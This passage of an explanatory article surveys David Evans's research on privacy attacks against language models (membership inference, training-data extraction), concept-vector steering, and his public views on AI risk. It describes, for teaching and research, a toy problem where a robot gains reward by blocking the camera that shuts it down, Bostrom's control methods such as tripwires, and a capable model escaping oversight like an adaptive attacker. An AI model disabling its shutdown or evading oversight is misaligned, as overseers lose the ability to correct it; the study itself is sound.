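In the Texas data, 72% of patients are not Hispanic, so an attack that gets ethnicity right 74% of the time has an advantage of only 0.07.

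Salem and colleagues worked out, for every pair of risks, whether protection against one implies protection against the other. Protection in the differential privacy game implies protection against reconstruction, membership inference and attribute inference, but not against distribution inference. This is because differential privacy hides each individual's contribution while keeping the overall statistics as accurate as possible, and a distribution inference attacker wants those statistics.

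The attribute inference result doesn't contradict the hospital experiments, because the two assume different attackers. In the attribute inference game, the attacker already knows the population, so he can only gain information specific to the record from the model. The attacker in the hospital experiments, who has 50 records, also learns about the population. Differential privacy limits how much a patient's presence in the training data can improve his guess of that patient's ethnicity, but it doesn't stop him from using what he learns about the population to guess well about everyone.

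### Did a language model read this text?

Language models may also repeat their training data. *Combing for Credentials* (Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) studied this risk in "smart reply" systems, which developers tune on real emails or chats to suggest answers to messages. Earlier extraction attacks needed unrestricted queries to the model, which these systems don't allow. The team's attack instead exploited the standard phrasing that tends to surround sensitive data. Differential privacy appeared to be a reasonably effective defence.

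Membership inference turned out to be much harder on large models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained them on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, code and other text with its own held-out test set, so members came from the training set and non-members from the test set.

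All five attacks use the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. The loss attack uses this directly. The reference attack subtracts another model's loss, to adjust for text that any model would predict easily. The zlib attack divides the loss by the size of the compressed text, the neighbourhood attack compares the loss with that on slightly altered copies, and Min-k uses only the words the model found least likely. The team scored the attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. Over the whole Pile, the best score against the largest model was 0.558. Only computer code gave scores above 0.6.

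Duan and colleagues offered two reasons for the attacks' weak results. The first is that developers train large models on huge amounts of text and show them most of it only about once, which leaves little trace of any one document. In support of this, the attacks worked better on models that had seen their data several times. The second is that members and non-members overlap. In an average Wikipedia test article, over 30% of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data. When the team kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the attacks scored higher. Overlap can't explain everything, since code had the most overlap and was still the easiest to attack.

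Some earlier papers had reported scores above 0.7. They had taken members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Duan and colleagues tried this with Wikipedia, using articles from August 2023 onwards as non-members, while the members dated from before March 2020. The AUC scores for the 12-billion-parameter model were:

| Attack | Ordinary non-members | Low-overlap non-members | Newer non-members |
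|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
| Min-k | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

The model and the attacks are the same in every column. New articles mention new people, events and terms, so the attacks were partly detecting the date. On its blog, the University of Virginia group describes such success as a sign of distribution inference, not necessarily of membership inference. Suri and Pratyush Maini used the same argument on the blog to re-examine a method that had won a 2024 best-paper award at EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference. Duan and colleagues were more cautious about the earlier papers. They could not reproduce the exact experiments, so they could not say that dates explained the whole difference.

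They also questioned whether exact membership is the right thing to test. When they replaced one token (a word or part of a word) in a training document with a random one, the attacks almost always classified the altered document as a non-member, even though it still contained nearly all the private information.

The attacks in that study needed little computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest known attacks, LiRA, which requires the attacker to train many reference models. They ran it on models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. LiRA clearly beat guessing, so pre-training leaves a detectable trace, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This is a modest gain, and few attackers have the computing resources to achieve it, so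 the main finding of Duan and colleagues still holds for ordinary attackers.

### When the model repeats its training text

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, argue that low membership risk doesn't show that a large language model is fairly safe for the people and publishers whose text it learned from, because extraction is a different risk. Differential privacy limits how much more likely a model is to produce a passage after training on it, but someone worried about copying cares how likely that is in absolute terms.

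If p₀ is the chance of producing the passage from general knowledge of the language, and p₁ the chance with access to the trained model, then with δ = 0

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀).

At ε = 1, a passage's probability can rise from a p₀ of one in a billion to at most about 2.7 in a billion. This limit protects a random password very well and is consistent with the smart-reply result. But the probability of a famous passage with a p₀ of 0.5 can rise to 0.73. The argument therefore matters most for copyrighted or widely repeated text, and when nobody can estimate p₀ well, which is common with natural language.

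They propose to measure extraction directly. A service is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to make it produce any protected run of l tokens. To estimate b, they feed the real text through the model once and record where each correct next token ranks among the model's predictions. Many services let users restrict the choice to the top k tokens and raise the "temperature", which evens out the odds among them. If the correct token ranks fourth, the attacker can raise its chance to at most one in four. Multiplying these chances for every token limits the chance of producing the whole passage in one query. If every token in a 50-token passage ranks first except one that ranks second and one that ranks fourth, the limit is 1/8, so b is 3 and eight queries would be enough on average.

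No real attacker could do this well, because that would require knowing each correct token's rank and changing the settings to match. Liu and colleagues chose this worst case because tests with fixed settings can miss a lot. With the common choice of k = 40, for example, the model can never produce a passage containing even one token ranked 41st.

In tests on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, repetitive boilerplate, such as form emails, was especially easy to extract, as were unusual passages whose continuation is nearly certain once the model has the beginning. The membership attacks that best correct for how predictable a text is did poorly at identifying these passages. Some text that was never in the training data was also easy to extract, so ease of extraction doesn't prove that the model memorised anything. As a defence, two kinds of further training together cut the share of book passages that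 could be extracted with 2^32 queries (about four billion) from 20% to 0.4%.

Models can also reproduce memorised passages with small differences. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) introduces a way to calculate, with little computation, a minimum probability that a model will produce a near-copy of a passage. Counting near-copies revealed substantially more memorised text than counting only exact matches.

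### Search data in court

Evans testified as an expert on privacy in *US v. Google* in 2025, for the United States and 52 state partners, after a judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government wanted Google to share search data with its rivals, and Google objected that this would risk its users' privacy. Sharing the data is difficult because rare queries are more likely than common ones to identify the people who typed them, and are also the ones a small search engine is least likely to have seen.

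The Justice Department published the slides Evans used, with one redaction. He wrote on the University of Virginia group's site that he would wait for the judgment before sharing his thoughts on the case. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some of its data on how users interact with results.

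## Language models and Evans's public views on AI risk, 2018–2026

### Why nobody can fully check a model

In December 2018 Evans gave a public lecture at the University of Maryland, *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy?* In the abstract he posted on his Security Research Group's site, he said he would survey reasons why building trustworthy machine learning systems is "inherently impossible".

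In the slides, Evans explained that people use machine learning for tasks they don't understand well enough to program. If they could state exactly what the model should do in every case, they wouldn't need it. Without such a specification, nobody can prove that a trained model is always right. Evans thought the best one could hope for was to verify certain properties, such as that a small change to an input never changes the output.

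He showed one such check on handwritten digits. It combined feature squeezing with a classifier trained by other researchers' provable method. For 970 of 1,000 digits, the check proved that an attacker who altered each pixel by up to a tenth of its range could not change the answer without detection. Of the other 30, the classifier got 13 wrong with no attack, and 17 were vulnerable. The guarantee covers only tiny images and one type of change. Evans ended by listing the remaining gaps: verification worked only for tiny models, researchers' threat models were unrealistic, the real threats were unclear, and attackers often broke experimental defences quickly.

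Evans made a related case to business readers in 2019, in *AI Systems Are Complex and Fragile*, an essay for BRINK News. He called AI systems "fundamentally fragile" and described four risks:

- A model may learn an accident of its training data. One classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the wolf pictures, much as the malware detectors his group attacked had relied on missing pages.
- Someone may fool it on purpose, for example with glasses whose printed pattern makes a face-recognition system take the wearer for somebody else.
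- It may repeat the bias in its data. A company trained a résumé scanner on its own staff's résumés, mostly from men, and the scanner learned to mark women down.
- It may reveal private data, such as Social Security numbers from the emails it was trained on.

Evans advised organisations to work out how a system could fail, limit the trust they place in it, and check whether a simpler method would do as well. His example was a well-known model, suspected of racial bias, for predicting which defendants would reoffend. Three rules based on age, sex and number of prior offences predicted reoffending equally well.

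Evans's essay describes the models of its time, which had millions of parameters and made one kind of prediction, accurately when new data resembled the training data. Language models now have billions of parameters and handle tasks nobody specifically trained them for, and no set of three rules can replace a system that writes software. But his advice on simpler methods still holds for narrow decisions such as bail and loans, and his advice to limit trust applies to any type of model.

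### The questions he teaches

Evans's courses show which questions he takes seriously, but not his answers. In October 2018 he gave a seminar class on the *AI Control Problem*, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of ways to control a very capable AI. Some of these limit what the AI can do, for example by cutting off its access to the world or setting tripwires that reveal bad behaviour. Others are meant to give it safe goals. Evans asked students to explain why Bostrom thought each method insufficient, say why it might work anyway, and take a side.

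His slides also included a toy problem in which a robot earns a point for each box it pushes onto a black square, and a camera shuts it down after the first box. The robot could earn more points by blocking the camera, so the reward creates an incentive to disable the safeguard.

Evans set a 2023 graduate seminar the goal of learning about generative AI's potential for good and harm, and about ways to reduce the harm, mostly through technical means but also through policy. The LLM Risks Seminar's *Summary of Semester* lists alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) in week 2 and lessons from regulating other dangerous technologies in week 13.

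In 2020, Evans and Thomas Nachbar of the university's law school published an essay on algorithms and anti-discrimination law, including the legal limits on adjusting an algorithm to make its results fairer. They taught a course on law and AI in autumn 2025.

### Do methods for making models reliable work?

Late in 2025 Evans gave a talk at the University of Wisconsin, mostly on Hannah Cyberey's research. In the abstract, posted with the Security Research Group's *EMNLP* announcement, he wrote that language models increasingly influence what people write, think and do, but that our ability to measure and control these systems "is inadequate". He argued for methods that analyse and change a model's internal representations (patterns of activity inside it), in addition to measuring its outputs. He had described the goal more broadly in October on *AI Exchange @ UVA Podcast (Episode 4)*, whose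 stated topic was that trustworthy AI depends on security, privacy, fairness and explainability.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* (Jerge and Evans, 2025) provides some of the evidence that measurement is inadequate. Inference-time methods leave the model unchanged and alter how people query it. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Self-consistency takes the most common of several answers. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions such as looking something up. Tree and graph of thoughts explore several lines of reasoning, and multi-agent debate has copies of a model criticise one another's answers.

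Earlier papers had tested such methods on different benchmarks and models, which made their results hard to compare. Jerge and Evans ran all six methods on a common set. According to the Security Research Group's *TMLR* summary, every method made results worse on at least one benchmark. All six improved average results on only two benchmarks, one of school mathematics problems and one of merging documents. Methods that helped weaker models a lot often did nothing for better ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a published gain will carry over to a different task or a newer model.

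### Finding and changing a concept inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept. Researchers usually find one by collecting two sets of prompts that people have labelled, such as sentences about women and sentences about men, averaging the activations for each set, and subtracting one average from the other.

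Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, let the model's own predictions replace the labels. They gave each model sentences full of words with gender associations and asked which gender the sentence described. For each prompt x they computed

s = P(female words) − P(male words),

where P is the probability the model gives to those words as its next output. Prompts with a score above 0.05 went into a female group, those below −0.05 into a male group, and the rest counted as neutral. For the female group, they then calculated at each layer

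v = Σ s · (h − h₀) / Σ s,

where h is the activation at the end of the prompt and h₀ is the average for neutral prompts. Subtracting h₀ removes activity that has nothing to do with gender. Multiplying by s makes a prompt with a score of 0.9 count nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. They did the same for the male group, scaled both results to length one, and subtracted the male vector from the female one. Finally, they used a separate set of prompts to pick the layer whose vector best matched the gender the model went on to name.

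The vector can both measure and change the model's state. The measurement is the projection, which is how far the activation lies along the vector. To change the state, the team added a multiple of the projection:

h′ = h + λ · projection.

At λ = −1 this removes the gender component completely. A state 3 units towards "female" moves back by 3, and a state 1 unit towards "male" moves back by 1. At λ = −2 each state ends up equally far on the other side. An older method adds the same amount to every input, so it can correct some too much and others too little. Neither method requires retraining the model.

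The team tested eight open models with between 1.8 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their bias score is the root mean square of s over the test prompts, so 0 means that the model always gives female and male words equal probability, and 1 is the maximum. They applied the new correction with both kinds of vector:

| Model | No correction | Usual vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
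| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The new vector did better on six models and needs no labelled data. But a vector that measured bias accurately didn't always remove it fully. On both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the projections had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' scores, yet the correction removed nearly all the measured bias from Mistral-Nemo and only about half of it from Llama.

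The score also counts some correct answers as bias. The team replaced explicit gender words with neutral ones in only half of the data. In the other half, if a sentence says "she", a model that answers "female" has read it correctly. A low score therefore shows that the team suppressed the gender signal, which is broader than removing stereotypes. Models need that signal for some uses, such as translation.

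Two further tests on Qwen-1.8B, the smallest model, used tasks closer to harmful bias. In one, the model had to fill in a missing pronoun, as in a sentence about a surgeon reassuring a patient. The vector still tracked the model's preferences, with a correlation of 0.82, but its zero point was wrong for the new task. It scored most sentences as more female than the model's answers were, so the correction did too little for answers that leaned male. A stronger correction didn't help until the team reset the zero point using a third of the new task's examples.

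In the other test, the model had to name the job of a person with a given first name in a given industry. Before the correction, the answers for men's and women's names differed most for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. The correction, again with a reset zero point, narrowed most of the gaps.

Cyberey and colleagues acknowledged that representing gender as a single line from female to male oversimplifies it, and that a model can look fair on gender overall while treating some subgroup, such as women of one ethnicity, unfairly. In related work, Cyberey and Evans studied how to measure and control censorship in language models.

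AI companies also measure what happens inside their models, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. But the gender study gives little reason to rely on such measurements as the main defence. Even for a single concept, the method needed adjustment when the task changed, and nobody in the study tried to defeat the measurement. Attempts of that kind exposed the weaknesses of feature squeezing.

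### What he told his students in 2026

In spring 2026 Evans taught a course on AI and humanity. His *Syllabus* listed fairness, privacy, copyright, robustness, safety, economic disruption and "cultural diminishment" as expected topics. Students wrote the public notes on each class. According to the instructions on the *Class Blogs* page, Evans reviewed the notes and posted an edited version. The notes are therefore good evidence of his views, but students wrote everything except a few comments he added.

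Evans was sceptical of some promises from AI companies. In January the class discussed *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hossain, Chen and colleagues report in *Class 4* that Evans thought Amodei too optimistic in hoping that AI could help end global poverty in five to ten years, because poverty is largely not a technology problem. He told the class about Dean Kamen, an inventor who designed a water purifier for poor countries. Coca-Cola agreed to help distribute it if Kamen designed a drinks dispenser. The dispensers are now widespread, but deaths from unsafe water remain high. Evans did expect driverless cars to spread rapidly and have a large effect on road deaths.

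His recorded comments on regulation are mostly about who should pay when AI causes harm. Bernas, O'Dwyer and colleagues report in *Class 12* that he found the word "developer" too vague, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public. He asked whether a company that keeps control of its model should bear the same responsibility as one that releases the parameters for others to modify. He said that courts can hold companies liable without new laws, and that new rules might clarify matters but might also give a defence to a company that followed them and still caused harm. He accepted that differing state laws are a valid concern, but thought the federal government was not very effective at passing laws.

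Two days later he himself presented the class's news item on AI safety and the Pentagon. Anthropic had just revised its safety policy, dropping its unilateral commitment to pause, and the Pentagon was threatening to label the company a supply-chain risk. The notes by Lifland, Thodupunuri and colleagues record the class's views on the Pentagon dispute, but none attributed to Evans.

Evans also works as an expert witness in lawsuits over AI. He told the class that he takes only cases that are fun and that he supports. Diomede, Elahi and colleagues mention a March hearing in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity.

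Evans made his clearest statement on catastrophe on 16 April, when students could ask him anything. One asked for his "p(doom)", the probability he assigns to AI ending humanity. *Class 25*, by Bernas, O'Dwyer and colleagues, records his answer as "essentially 0". He also thought that talking about the risk distracts people from working on solving problems.

Evans was also optimistic about work. About five years earlier, he had given a talk predicting that nobody would lose their job and everyone would have work that draws on their humanity, and he told the class he still believed it. But he also expected few jobs in low-level programming, and thought the next generation would find it harder to acquire the skills his students had learned before AI tools were common.

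In a comment he added to the notes, Evans wrote that he was a bit embarrassed by a 2014 prediction that implied an end to world poverty by 2029, but thought his predictions that year about secure multi-party computation had turned out well. Around 1991 he had found AI less interesting to work on than programming languages and, later, security. Around 2015 he became convinced that AI security was a good area to start working in.

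### From security to AI safety

Evans has said that nobody can fully specify what a learned model should do, that defences often fail soon after publication, that organisations should limit their trust in AI, and that current tools for measuring and controlling language models are inadequate. These points about security bear directly on AI safety, and his group's experiments support each of them to some degree.

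His answer on extinction is much less well supported. The notes contain no argument for the figure, and experience of breaking classifiers is weak evidence about the long-term future of humanity. Others who know the technology well disagree. Amodei, for example, signed the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Evans's answer is compatible with his concern about inadequate control, since AI could harm many people without ending humanity, so it is not a general assurance that AI is safe.

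Evans doesn't appear to have argued in public that safeguards against a capable model trying to escape human oversight could fail, though a reader may reasonably infer this from his research. Such a model would act like an adaptive attacker, and adaptive attackers have beaten most defences. His 2018 lecture slides mention "out of control AI" as one kind of harm, and he has taught Bostrom's control problem, but he seems to have given no estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI.

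Evans also does not appear to have said whether governments or companies should pause AI development. He came closest in a March 2026 class on nuclear weapons. According to *Class 15*, by Ramaka, Pavuloori and colleagues, he explained that the early test-ban agreements left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them. The fast Fourier transform, a faster way to analyse seismic signals, later let scientists distinguish a bomb from an earthquake. An agreement to pause AI would face the same problem, because each country would need to check that the others were complying, but the notes don't record Evans making that comparison. The reading for that class was John von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, in which von Neumann wrote that humanity had come through similar tests before. In *Readings for Week 8*, Evans objected to an editor's description of the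 essay as "characteristically pessimistic".
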